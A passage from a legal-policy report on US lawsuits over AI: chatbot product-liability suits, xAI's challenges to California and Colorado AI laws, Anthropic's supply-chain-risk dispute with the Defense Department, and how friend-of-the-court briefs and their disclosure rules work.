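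Complaints filed since then take a similar approach. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee over the death of Tiru Chabba in the Florida State University shooting. According to Rinkerman, Joshi argues that ChatGPT is a product under Florida law and cites OpenAI's own description of it as one. She pleads defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She also pleads negligent entrustment, a claim Garcia's case did not need. Negligent entrustment means giving something dangerous to a person unfit to use it, and Joshi's theory is that OpenAI could have suspended the shooter's account.

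OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT is a product and has also raised a free speech defense. In October, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that the widow of one victim had asked the court to reject that defense. The Florida State cases could therefore produce the next rulings on both questions in *Garcia*, again under Florida law. The judge could distinguish Conway's order because the user in these cases harmed other people. The plaintiffs can reply that the duty in *McCain* covers foreseeable risks to others.

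### Gains and losses

Garcia's lawyers gained the most. They kept nearly every claim, won the right to seek evidence on whether the Florida court had power over the founders, and obtained a settlement and an order that other plaintiffs can cite. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Statement Tech Justice Law Project*, their co-counsel Meetali Jain described a "defective product that led to her child's death", though this was still only an allegation. By settling, the lawyers gave up the chance of an appeals ruling, which might have bound other courts but could also have gone against them. Settling was a reasonable choice because their client was grieving and their case on causation was uncertain.

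The lawsuit also gave Garcia a public platform and some information about her son's death, though less than she wanted. In September 2025, she told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read messages Sewell sent in his last minutes, but that she could not see them because the company called them trade secrets (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). She asked Congress to give parents access to such data, require safety testing and age checks, and protect state product liability law. A confidential settlement can't establish any of those rules for other families.

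Character Technologies lost the ruling but avoided a trial and the risk that a higher court would reject its speech defense. Conway faulted the company for relying on analogies it had not explained, and a fuller account of its own choices might have led to a more favorable ruling. Google fared worse in one respect, because it could not appeal an order that now gives plaintiffs a theory to use against other suppliers of AI models and computing power.

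The free-speech groups got neither the appeal they asked for nor permission to file their briefs. FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, warned that the order might stand for years, and now that the case has settled, the order can't be reversed on appeal. But the groups are in a better position than the headlines suggest, because Conway never held that chatbot output is unprotected. They can file the same arguments in the Florida State cases, this time before the judge rules.

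## Lawsuits over government action on AI

AI companies also sue governments. A developer that objects to a new law can ask a judge to block it before officials enforce it against anyone. The case that has gone furthest, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns a modest California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The case matters for advanced AI because two state laws on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also rely largely on disclosure.

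### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers almost any generative AI system that Californians can use, including free ones and those released as far back as 2022. The developer has to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists the twelve topics the summary must address. The topics include who supplied or owns the datasets, how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer paid for them, and how and why it cleaned them. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself or any code.

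AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. It is unclear how much detail a training data summary needs. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) found that the attorney general had issued no guidance when the law took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries anyway, and OpenAI's was especially general.

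Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary of its own, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that the law took its property, was too vague and violated its right not to speak.

### The March 2026 ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction but agreed that xAI had standing. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the threat of enforcement was credible because xAI had complied with the law only in part and California would not rule out enforcing it against the company. A company that objects to a statute can therefore get into federal court much more easily than a group that fears a catastrophe, because the company can point to officials with the power to penalize it.

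The property claim rested on the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that revealing them can be a taking if the government had promised to keep them confidential. Bernal found xAI's claim too abstract. The company said that differences between AI developers' datasets matter to competition, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. The need for secrecy doesn't excuse the omission, since companies can give a court such details under seal.

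A developer with better evidence could have a stronger takings claim. Sokhansanj points out that AB 2013 applies to models released before it passed, when developers had less reason to expect that they would have to disclose their data. But a developer that won might still have to disclose its data, because the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally shouldn't block a taking if the owner can get compensation afterward.

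xAI argued that the statute is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is not exhaustive. Bernal noted that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He left other questions for later, including whether the law treats data used to develop a model differently from data used to train it. xAI's objection to "high-level summary" is fair, because the phrase could describe one paragraph or fifty pages, but the attorney general could fix that by issuing guidance.

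### Three tests for compelled speech

The speech claim could affect far more laws. The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them, and the result often depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The state has to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it, and few laws pass.
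- **Intermediate scrutiny** comes from *Central Hudson* (1980) and applies to commercial speech. The state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** comes from a 1985 case about lawyers who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. The state could make them add that those clients might still owe court costs. A required commercial disclosure passes if it is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial state interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

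Courts usually define commercial speech as speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. A training data summary does not propose one, but Bernal classified it as commercial speech because it helps people decide which AI model to use. He relied on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld, by a 2–1 vote according to PYMNTS, an Oregon law that makes drug companies report how they price expensive drugs.

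Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny. He was inclined to think that AB 2013 would pass the *Zauderer* test, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. According to his order, xAI had asked for *Zauderer*, which is less strict than the test he chose.

The judge said it was hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary of training data. But he said evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use or that the law is broader than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires showing that a win is likely.

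xAI's best argument on appeal concerns this last step. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports its complaint that Bernal relied on what California might prove someday. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to justify its law, and the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever has the burden of proof at trial also has it at the injunction stage. If the evidence was too thin to decide whether the law was justified, that should have counted against California. The state can answer that in *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit did not require evidence that disclosure would lower drug prices.

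### Outside briefs in the Ninth Circuit

California told the appeals court that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", and in July 2026 several outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), or LASST, filed one for itself and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. LASST compared the summaries to ingredient labels and pointed out that xAI's own lawyer had compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

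LASST also had to address an unfavorable precedent, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case, the Ninth Circuit sided with Musk's social network, X, against a California law that made platforms report how they handled content such as hate speech. The court reasoned that these reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested political topics. LASST replied that the source and size of a dataset are facts, and that xAI can describe them in its own words. This argument works for most of the twelve topics, but less well for a company's reasons for cleaning its data, which may include removing material it considers politically biased.

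The coalition wanted the court to replace Bernal's test with the more lenient *Zauderer* test. It listed several state interests besides informed shopping, including public health, privacy and keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data. But xAI says that in the trial court California relied only on consumers' interest, and under *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), a court applying *Central Hudson* may not supply interests that the state did not put forward. The extra interests would therefore help much more under *Zauderer*.

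The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supported California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its position that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. Judges may find the institute's support more persuasive because it normally opposes government control of speech. Its support also shows that free-speech groups don't always side with AI companies, though they largely did over the appeal in the Character.AI case.

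A third brief came from AI researchers and two organizations, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argued that nobody can properly assess a model without basic facts about its training data. One of their examples was benchmark contamination, in which a model trains on the questions later used to test it and so appears more capable than it is. This is a good reply to xAI's claim that consumers can't use the summaries, because independent testers can use them on consumers' behalf. But a tester would not learn much from a summary as general as OpenAI's.

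### The argument of 18 November 2026

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 18 November. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, they seemed skeptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and AB 2013 remains in force.

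The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, was then nine days old, and it offers one answer to Forrest's question. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains how a divided panel treated three kinds of disclosure. The panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about the company that matter to investors. It found that the state probably can't require them to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which concern other people's conduct. It reached the same conclusion about a required report on the financial risks climate change poses to the company. The majority held that this report calls for subjective predictions on a politically contested issue, so it isn't commercial speech.

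AB 2013 mostly resembles the first group. xAI could compare the questions about data ownership to the questions about suppliers, but a developer chooses its training data and doesn't choose how a customer drives. If the panel follows *Sanchez*, California should win this appeal. The part of *Sanchez* that California lost matters more for safety laws.

### What the tests mean for SB 53 and the RAISE Act

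SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a powerful new model, report serious safety incidents to a state agency, and send that agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

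No appeals court has ruled on these laws. The Ninth Circuit's other decisions suggest that some duties are much safer than others:

| Duty | Closest precedent | Prospects in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Report a safety incident to a state agency | Oregon's drug price reports, upheld | Good |
| Publish which safety tests the company ran and what they found | A company's own emissions, upheld | Good if the law asks for facts |
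| Publish an assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe | Climate risk reports, probably unconstitutional | Uncertain |
| Follow the safety framework it has published | No close precedent, since this regulates conduct | Good, but depends on the duty to publish |

The third duty is the most open to legal challenge, because an assessment of catastrophic risk is a prediction, and experts and politicians disagree about whether AI could kill large numbers of people. A developer that considers the danger exaggerated could argue that the state is forcing it to take a position, as X argued over hate speech. California would have to answer that the developer is describing its own product and tests, while the climate reports asked companies to predict how outside events would affect them. That difference is real, but the *Sanchez* majority's objection to subjective predictions could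 apply to both.

The companies have already published safety reports, which helps both sides. LASST lists reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and these are good evidence that disclosure is not much of a burden. But the *Sanchez* panel thought that the state could have encouraged voluntary reports on climate risk instead of requiring them. A developer could make the same argument about AI, citing the same safety reports. California should answer that a company that publishes voluntarily can stop at any time, including when its results are most alarming.

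Under the *Zauderer* test, a state could safely require a list of tests and results, but it would have more trouble requiring a warning. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit blocked California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. A required warning that a model could cause a catastrophe might fail for the same reason. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by letting developers write their own assessments.

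Under intermediate scrutiny, states would need evidence that disclosure reduces the risk. A legislature can prepare by recording, before it passes a law, cases in which published test results led a company to fix a problem or let outsiders find one. Courts may suspend a law while they consider it, even if they eventually uphold it. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, warned in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that repeated requests for injunctions could stop and restart disclosure laws unpredictably while models become more capable.

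Transformer reports that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if courts applied strict scrutiny. This is probably right for AB 2013 but somewhat too pessimistic for the safety laws, since preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The state would have more difficulty showing that the public has to see the information, because a judge could decide that confidential reports to a regulator would protect people equally well with less compelled speech. States could then still learn about dangerous models, but independent researchers and the public could not check whether the regulator was doing its job.

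A win for xAI on its property claim would threaten SB 53 less, because SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve that may also make the disclosures less informative. None of the tests would stop a state from regulating what developers do. If courts made disclosure laws very hard to defend, legislatures might turn to mandatory testing or licensing, which most developers would like even less.

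### A drug-pricing case at the Supreme Court

xAI is also trying to remove the precedent that Bernal relied on. The drug companies' trade association asked the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Twenty-two days after losing before Bernal, xAI filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting the request. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the company argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit, because almost any fact about a product could interest some customer. A state could make Hermès explain how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or make Coca-Cola reveal its formula. It cited Bernal's order as proof that the damage had already spread beyond drugs.

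The objection is serious, and Forrest's question in November was similar. But xAI's solution would limit the *Zauderer* test almost entirely to correcting misleading advertisements. According to a footnote in the brief, health and safety warnings may also qualify because of their long history. States defending SB 53 could quote that footnote, but they would have to persuade a court that a report on catastrophic risk is similar to a warning on a medicine bottle.

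On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether it should take *Stolfi*. According to *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026), the Court makes about a dozen such requests a year, and a request indicates that the justices are seriously considering a case. If they took *Stolfi* and reversed it, a Ninth Circuit ruling for California in *xAI v. Bonta* might not last. LASST argued that older Ninth Circuit decisions support AB 2013 even without *Stolfi*, but the Supreme Court could override those too. The most important ruling on AI safety disclosures may therefore come from a case about drug prices, in which states with AI laws can take part only by filing briefs.

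### Colorado and the Justice Department

In spring 2026, xAI challenged a second state law, this time in Colorado, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) lists both challenges. The Colorado law, passed in 2024, required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when a system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI argued that the law would force it to change its models' outputs to match the state's opinions about fairness. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted AI used to increase diversity.

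The department intervened, becoming a party that could make its own claims and appeal. Intervention also let the federal government challenge a state AI law without waiting for Congress to override such laws.

Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. Courts generally won't rule on a law that no longer exists, so the original claims may never produce a precedent. xAI still got much of what it wanted, and the suit added to the pressure on legislators to change the law. But they had already postponed it before the suit, and Governor Jared Polis had asked for revisions when he signed it.

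xAI's speech argument in Colorado would reach further than its argument in California. AB 2013 only makes a developer describe its model. If a court accepted the Colorado argument, a developer could use the holding against a rule that models must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The state would have a strong reply, since preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, but it would have to defend each such rule under strict scrutiny. Colorado could have defended its law on narrower grounds, because a lender that uses software to reject applicants is making a decision, and discrimination laws have long applied to decisions.

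### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began when the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. The label can stop defense contractors from using a company's products in their military work, so the company can lose far more than one customer.

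Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the government was probably punishing the company for publicly criticizing its position. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, also calls the designation retaliatory. He uses the case to show how much a quick ruling can matter. Most AI lawsuits take years, and without the injunction Anthropic would have lost business the whole time, even if it eventually won.

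The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It had also acted under a second statute, which sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring a separate case there. In April that court refused to suspend the second designation while it reviewed the case. It considered the financial harm to one company less serious than the harm of judges managing military procurement during a conflict. The two rulings were temporary and concerned different orders, so they don't formally conflict, but the courts gave very different weight to the government's claim of military need.

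Neither ruling decided whether a developer may refuse military work. The government can choose its suppliers, and the San Francisco judge did not order it to keep buying Claude. A retaliation claim also depends on officials' motives. Anthropic had unusually good evidence because officials attacked it in public, but a more careful administration could impose the same designation and cite only technical concerns. A final win on retaliation grounds would protect a developer's right to argue publicly for limits on its technology, but would do less to help it enforce those limits.

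A ruling on the meaning of the procurement statutes could protect developers better. If an appeals court held that "supply chain risk" covers sabotage but not an open disagreement over contract terms, the government could not use the label against the next developer that refused its terms, whatever the government's motive. Congress could change the statute, but only publicly. Even with such a ruling in place, the president could turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to put its orders first. Courts have not decided whether that law could force a developer to provide a model without its usual restrictions, and for advanced AI that may become the more important question.

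## Friend-of-the-court briefs

A group that cares about a precedent but has no stake in the dispute usually can't become a party, but it can send the judges a friend-of-the-court brief. Federal judges are drafting a rule on joining a case at the appeal stage. According to Eid (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, such a brief would be the preferred way for an outsider to be heard under the draft. Concern about the precedent alone would not be enough to join, and most safety groups, free-speech groups and AI companies watching someone else's lawsuit have no other stake in it.

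### Who may file, and when

Anyone can file a friend-of-the-court brief at the Supreme Court through a lawyer admitted to practice there. Until 2023, outsiders needed the consent of both sides or the Court's permission. SCOTUSblog reported that the Court dropped this requirement because it was accepting virtually every brief. The Court's *Memorandum to Those Intending to File an Amicus Curiae Brief* (2023) sets a deadline of seven days after the supported side files its own brief. Private filers get 6,000 words while the Court is deciding whether to take a case and 8,000 once it has taken it. The first footnote must disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and name anyone who paid for it other than the filer, its members or its lawyers. The Court discourages outside briefs on emergency applications, such as a request to suspend a law within days, unless they add something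 of considerable help (Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 37*).

In the federal appeals courts, anyone other than the federal government or a state needs the consent of all parties or the court's permission to file. The deadline is again seven days, and the brief can be at most half the length of a party's main brief. The court can reject a brief that would force a judge to withdraw from the case, which stops a group from getting rid of a judge by hiring the law firm where the judge's spouse works.

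No national rule governs friend-of-the-court briefs in trial courts, so each judge decides whether to accept them. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway accepted one outside brief before her main ruling and later turned away four. Whether an outsider will be heard is therefore least certain in trial courts, where most AI disputes now are.

### What a useful brief adds

Each side's lawyers have a word limit and a client who wants to win, so they leave out much that a judge might want to know, including technical facts. For example, California's lawyers might not have thought to mention benchmark contamination, which AI researchers raised in *xAI v. Bonta*.

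An outside brief can also describe how a decision would affect people who aren't parties to the case. The DRI Center for Law and Public Policy, which represents defense lawyers, considers this one of the main uses of such briefs. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), a case about race in university admissions, retired military leaders told the Supreme Court that the armed forces needed a diverse officer corps. The university could have made the same point, but without their military experience. Justice O'Connor cited their brief in her majority opinion.

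For advanced AI, a brief may be most valuable when it offers the court a narrower ground for its decision. A chatbot company would like a court to hold that everything its model produces is speech, and a bereaved family would like the opposite. Neither has much reason to suggest a holding limited to text that people read. An outside group can suggest one without supporting either side.

New material helps a brief only up to a point. Spriggs and Wahlbeck's *Amicus curiae and the role of information at the Supreme Court* examined briefs from the Court's 1992 term. Most contained something the parties had not said, but the Court was more likely to use arguments the parties had also made. This makes sense because judges generally avoid deciding a case on a point that nobody has had a chance to contest. A new fact that supports a party's existing argument, or a limit on how far that argument should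 go, is more likely to help than a new legal theory.

### How coalitions form

A party's own lawyers usually start the process by listing the points they lack the space or credibility to make, then looking for organizations that could make them. A law firm or university clinic writes a draft, often for free, and the organizer circulates it to possible signers. The more signers a draft needs, the more likely someone will object to its sharpest paragraph.

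The writers have only seven days after the party's brief to file their own, so they have to begin weeks earlier, and parties often show them drafts so that they don't repeat the same material. At the Supreme Court, nobody can join two briefs at the same stage of a case or sign a brief after it is filed. The Court also forbids filers from thanking or crediting anyone who isn't a lawyer, so a machine learning researcher who wants the justices to know who vouches for the technical section has to sign as one of the friends of the court.

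Coalitions also form earlier, to persuade the Court to take a case. Mother Jones' *Billionaires know just how they want Supreme Court justices to rule* (2026) describes 13 briefs urging the Court to hear a fuel industry challenge to environmental regulation. Once the Court agreed, the same groups filed again. Political scientists have fairly consistently found that such briefs raise the chance of a hearing. Gregory Caldeira and John Wright (1988) found this even for briefs that asked the Court to refuse, presumably because any brief signals that the case matters. An AI company that is happy with a lower court's ruling might therefore do better not to file a brief opposing review.

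### Whether briefs change decisions

Outsiders now file more than 800 briefs a term at the Supreme Court, according to Mother Jones, about eight times as many as in the 1950s. *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making* (Mann and Fronk, 2021) counted about 4,500 briefs in 386 cases between 2013 and 2019, or nearly 12 per case. Those who fund the briefs presumably think they influence the Court.

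The best-known study of whether these briefs affect outcomes is by Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill (2000), who examined 6,141 Supreme Court cases from 1946 to 1995. Outsiders filed briefs in about 23% of cases in the first decade and 85% in the last. A party with one or two outside briefs won somewhat more often than expected if its opponent had none. A bigger advantage in briefs brought no further gain, so Kearney and Merrill concluded that the justices use briefs for information rather than counting them like votes.

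Paul Collins tested that idea more directly in *Friends of the Court* (2004). Briefs might help because they contain useful information or because they show the justices how many groups a ruling would affect, and Collins found better support for the first explanation. But who signs a brief seems to matter too. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) measured how well connected each group was to other groups that file briefs, in cases from 1946 to 2001. The side with better-connected groups did better when both sides had about the same number of briefs, but connections made little difference when one side had far more.

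None of these studies can show that a brief changed a result, because groups choose which cases to enter. Suppose that outside briefs have no effect. Of 200 cases, 100 are strong and plaintiffs win 80% of them, while 100 are weak and plaintiffs win 40%. Groups prefer to back winners, so they support the plaintiff in 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones. Plaintiffs with support then win 72 of their 100 cases (64 strong and 8 weak), while plaintiffs without it win 48 (16 strong and 32 weak). The 24-point gap arises entirely because the groups guessed well about who would win. Skilled lawyers create the same misleading gap, since they tend both to win and to recruit more supporters.

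Researchers can adjust for the strength of a case only as far as they can measure it. Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan (1993) tried to avoid this problem by matching cases that had friend-of-the-court support with similar cases that didn't, and found no difference in who won. This is one reason to think the briefs have little effect on who wins.

Another method is to look for a brief's words in the Court's opinion, as *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (Collins, Corley and Hamner, 2015) did with plagiarism-detection software. The justices borrowed more from briefs that were well argued, that repeated material found in other briefs, or that took an ideological position they liked. How much they borrowed also depended on who had filed the brief. Shared wording is better evidence than win rates because it suggests that somebody in the justice's office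 read the brief, but it doesn't show that the brief affected the outcome. A justice who has already decided may borrow a good paragraph from a brief that supports the same side, and a brief and an opinion that paraphrase the same precedent will have similar wording.

Later courts apply the rule as the opinion states it, so a group whose brief supplies a sentence the court uses to limit that rule may affect precedent more than a group whose side won.

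Nearly all of this research concerns the Supreme Court, which has not yet decided a case about a chatbot's liability. ProMarket's *The Robust Impact of Judicial Lobbying on the Development of Business Law* (2024) is a partial exception, drawing on briefs from 2005 to 2022 in fields that include product liability and consumer law. One clear brief may well have more influence on a trial judge who receives no others than on justices who receive twelve, but this is a guess.

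### Unchecked facts, hidden funding and coordinated campaigns

Friend-of-the-court briefs can make factual claims without the oath and cross-examination that trial witnesses face. This has become riskier as judges have come to rely on briefs for more than legal argument. Adam Feldman, whose analysis appears in TaxProf Blog's *The Rise of Law Profs' Amicus Briefs* (2026), found that Supreme Court justices increasingly turn to scholars' briefs for empirical claims and historical accounts. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court cited an outside brief to support its statement that some women regret having abortions, while conceding that it had found no reliable data.

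A party can use its own briefs to correct mistakes in outside briefs, but when it faces a dozen of them, it has little room to answer each one. In AI cases, an accurate statement about what models can do may also become false before the court rules.

The other complaints are about money. Mother Jones reports that a small number of conservative donors and networks gave $1.3 billion to 111 groups, which filed 626 briefs in 25 major cases. Critics worry that judges see dozens of apparently independent organizations and don't realize that the same few people fund them. But the total works out at about $2 million per brief, far more than a brief costs, so most of the money must have paid for other things, as Mother Jones acknowledges. Its count also leaves out groups on the left, which file plenty of briefs too. If Kearney and Merrill were right that a large advantage in numbers adds nothing,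 the donors may be wasting part of their money.

Zack Smith and Seth Lucas of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gave a more basic reply in *It's a Trap! A (Likely Unconstitutional) Solution in Search of a Problem* (2025). They argue that judges should decide cases on the merits, so the identity of a brief's backers should not matter. That would be persuasive if judges ignored identity, but the study of well-connected groups suggests that they don't. The federal judges who write the rules for appeals courts also said that courts sometimes consider who is speaking.

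Those judges have tried since 2021 to require more disclosure, after a request from two Democratic members of Congress. Their 2024 draft would also have made every private filer ask the court's permission. The Washington Legal Foundation, which files many such briefs, objected that this would limit access to the courts (WLF, 2024). More than 400 comment letters arrived. Lawyers for both defendants and plaintiffs joined in the criticism, according to SoCal Appellate's *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025). In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules kept the option of filing with the parties' consent.

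The version that went to the Supreme Court in October 2025 still required a group to name any member who had joined within the past year and had given more than $100 toward the brief. Without this requirement, a company could avoid disclosure by joining a friendly association just before paying for its brief. In March 2026, Dever and Eid (2026) withdrew the proposal in *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32* because senior judges feared that people would stop contributing if their membership became public. That fear has a serious basis in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court protected the civil rights group's membership list from a hostile state. The committee removed the requirement in April by five votes to one. On 3 June, its parent committee unanimously approved the rest of the proposal (Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced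 by Judicial Committee* (2026)).

The withdrawn amendments would have taken effect on 1 December 2026. The old rule therefore still applies, and a replacement can't take effect before December 2027 on the normal schedule. The revised version would make these changes:

| Subject | Current appeals court rule | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Party wrote or paid for the brief | Filer must disclose | Same, and the party must speak up if the filer doesn't |
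| Party controls the group | No specific disclosure | Filer must disclose majority ownership or control |
| Outsider paid for the brief | Filer must name any non-member | Only for more than $100 |
| Member paid for the brief | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| General donations to the group | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| New group | No disclosure of its age | Filer must give its founding date if under a year old |

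Eid's report defends the exemption for members partly on grounds of fairness. A large association can pay for briefs from its ordinary budget, while a small one has to raise money for each brief and would have to name its donors. This argument is reasonable, but the last two exemptions leave most of the problem unsolved. An AI developer could give a trade association $5 million a year for general purposes, and the association would never have to disclose it in its briefs.

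The U.S. Supreme Court writes its own rules and changed them even less. Its *Revisions to Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) require companies that are parties to a case to list their stock symbols, to help the justices spot conflicts of interest. Friend-of-the-court briefs remain exempt even from the older requirement to list a company's major owners.

### The Mosaic brief

In a copyright case in San Francisco, an outside group asked the court to do less. Book authors sued Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML for training language models on pirated copies of their books. The companies rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending largely on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Two judges of the same court had already found that training a model is a new and different purpose, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and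 *Kadrey v. Meta* (both 2025).

The authors want the court to reject fair use when a developer didn't acquire its copies lawfully. They also argue that a model harms their market if people can use it to write competing books, even books that copy nothing from theirs. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (August 2026) asks Judge Charles Breyer to adopt neither rule, apply existing law and leave any new rule to Congress.

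On pirated copies, EFF and Chamber of Progress reply that the judge in *Bartz* made a remark, not a holding. He doubted that copying from pirate sites could ever be fair, but said he didn't need to decide the case on that basis. They also argue that the outcome would affect people outside the lawsuit. At least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that includes copyrighted work. If developers had to license all of it, the groups say, only the richest could afford to build models. Databricks could make the same argument, but it is more persuasive from EFF, which has spent decades defending small users of copyrighted material.

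The argument about competing books is less successful. EFF and Chamber of Progress point to Naomi Novik, who learned her craft by writing stories about other authors' characters and went on to publish fantasy novels that compete with theirs. But Novik can write perhaps one book a year, while a model can produce thousands in a day. The authors' argument rests on that difference in scale, and the judge in *Kadrey* took it seriously. EFF and Chamber of Progress cite his opinion on other questions but don't respond to it on this one.

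They also say that large models are unlikely to produce infringing works, because each training example matters less as the training data grows. Their source is an MIT news release, published nine days before they filed, about a study of generated images. The judge would have to follow the footnote to learn that the study was about images. The Mosaic case is about text, and language models can memorize passages that appear many times in their training data.

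The request is narrow in that it asks for no new doctrine, but granting it would give the companies a complete win. An even narrower ruling was possible, like the one in *Kadrey*, where Meta won because the authors who sued had too little evidence that its model hurt their sales. Authors with better evidence could still make that argument.

### Judging a brief about an AI system

A clerk, a reporter or a possible signer can test a brief with these questions:

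- Who paid for it, and who pays the group's ordinary bills? The disclosure footnote answers only part of this, so look at the group's website and tax filings too.
- Does the position cost the signers anything? The Knight Institute's brief for California in *xAI v. Bonta* passes this test.
- Which system, version and date does each technical claim describe? A finding about image generators may not apply to a chatbot, and a finding about a chatbot may not apply to an agent with access to a bank account.
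- Does the source in the footnote support the sentence, and could the other side check it?
- Has anyone tested the claim in the trial court? If the outcome depends on a disputed fact, the judge may do better to wait for evidence.
- What does the brief contain that the party's own brief doesn't?
- How does it deal with the best precedent on the other side?
- What exact holding does it request, and what would that holding permit if the next defendant's system were far more capable?

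## Analogies, scholarship and the meaning of words

Many of the ideas in a friend-of-the-court brief are older than the case. They may come from a scholar who compared AI to something familiar, a committee that drafted a rule, or a researcher who asked the public what a word means. Judges and their clerks can also find this work on their own, and it can affect cases that nobody had in mind when it was written.

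### What a judge compares AI to

Judges in common-law countries often decide a new case by finding an old one that resembles it. Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, including a brain, a parrot, a slave, a weapon and electricity. Maas writes that courts rely on such comparisons because people are more comfortable with familiar categories, extending an old rule takes less effort than creating a new one, and judges who disagree about principles can still agree that two cases are alike.

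There is some evidence that comparisons change what people want done. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favored tougher law enforcement more than people who read about it as a "virus". Most people in both groups still preferred enforcement. The effect on judges may be weaker, because opposing lawyers will offer them competing comparisons.

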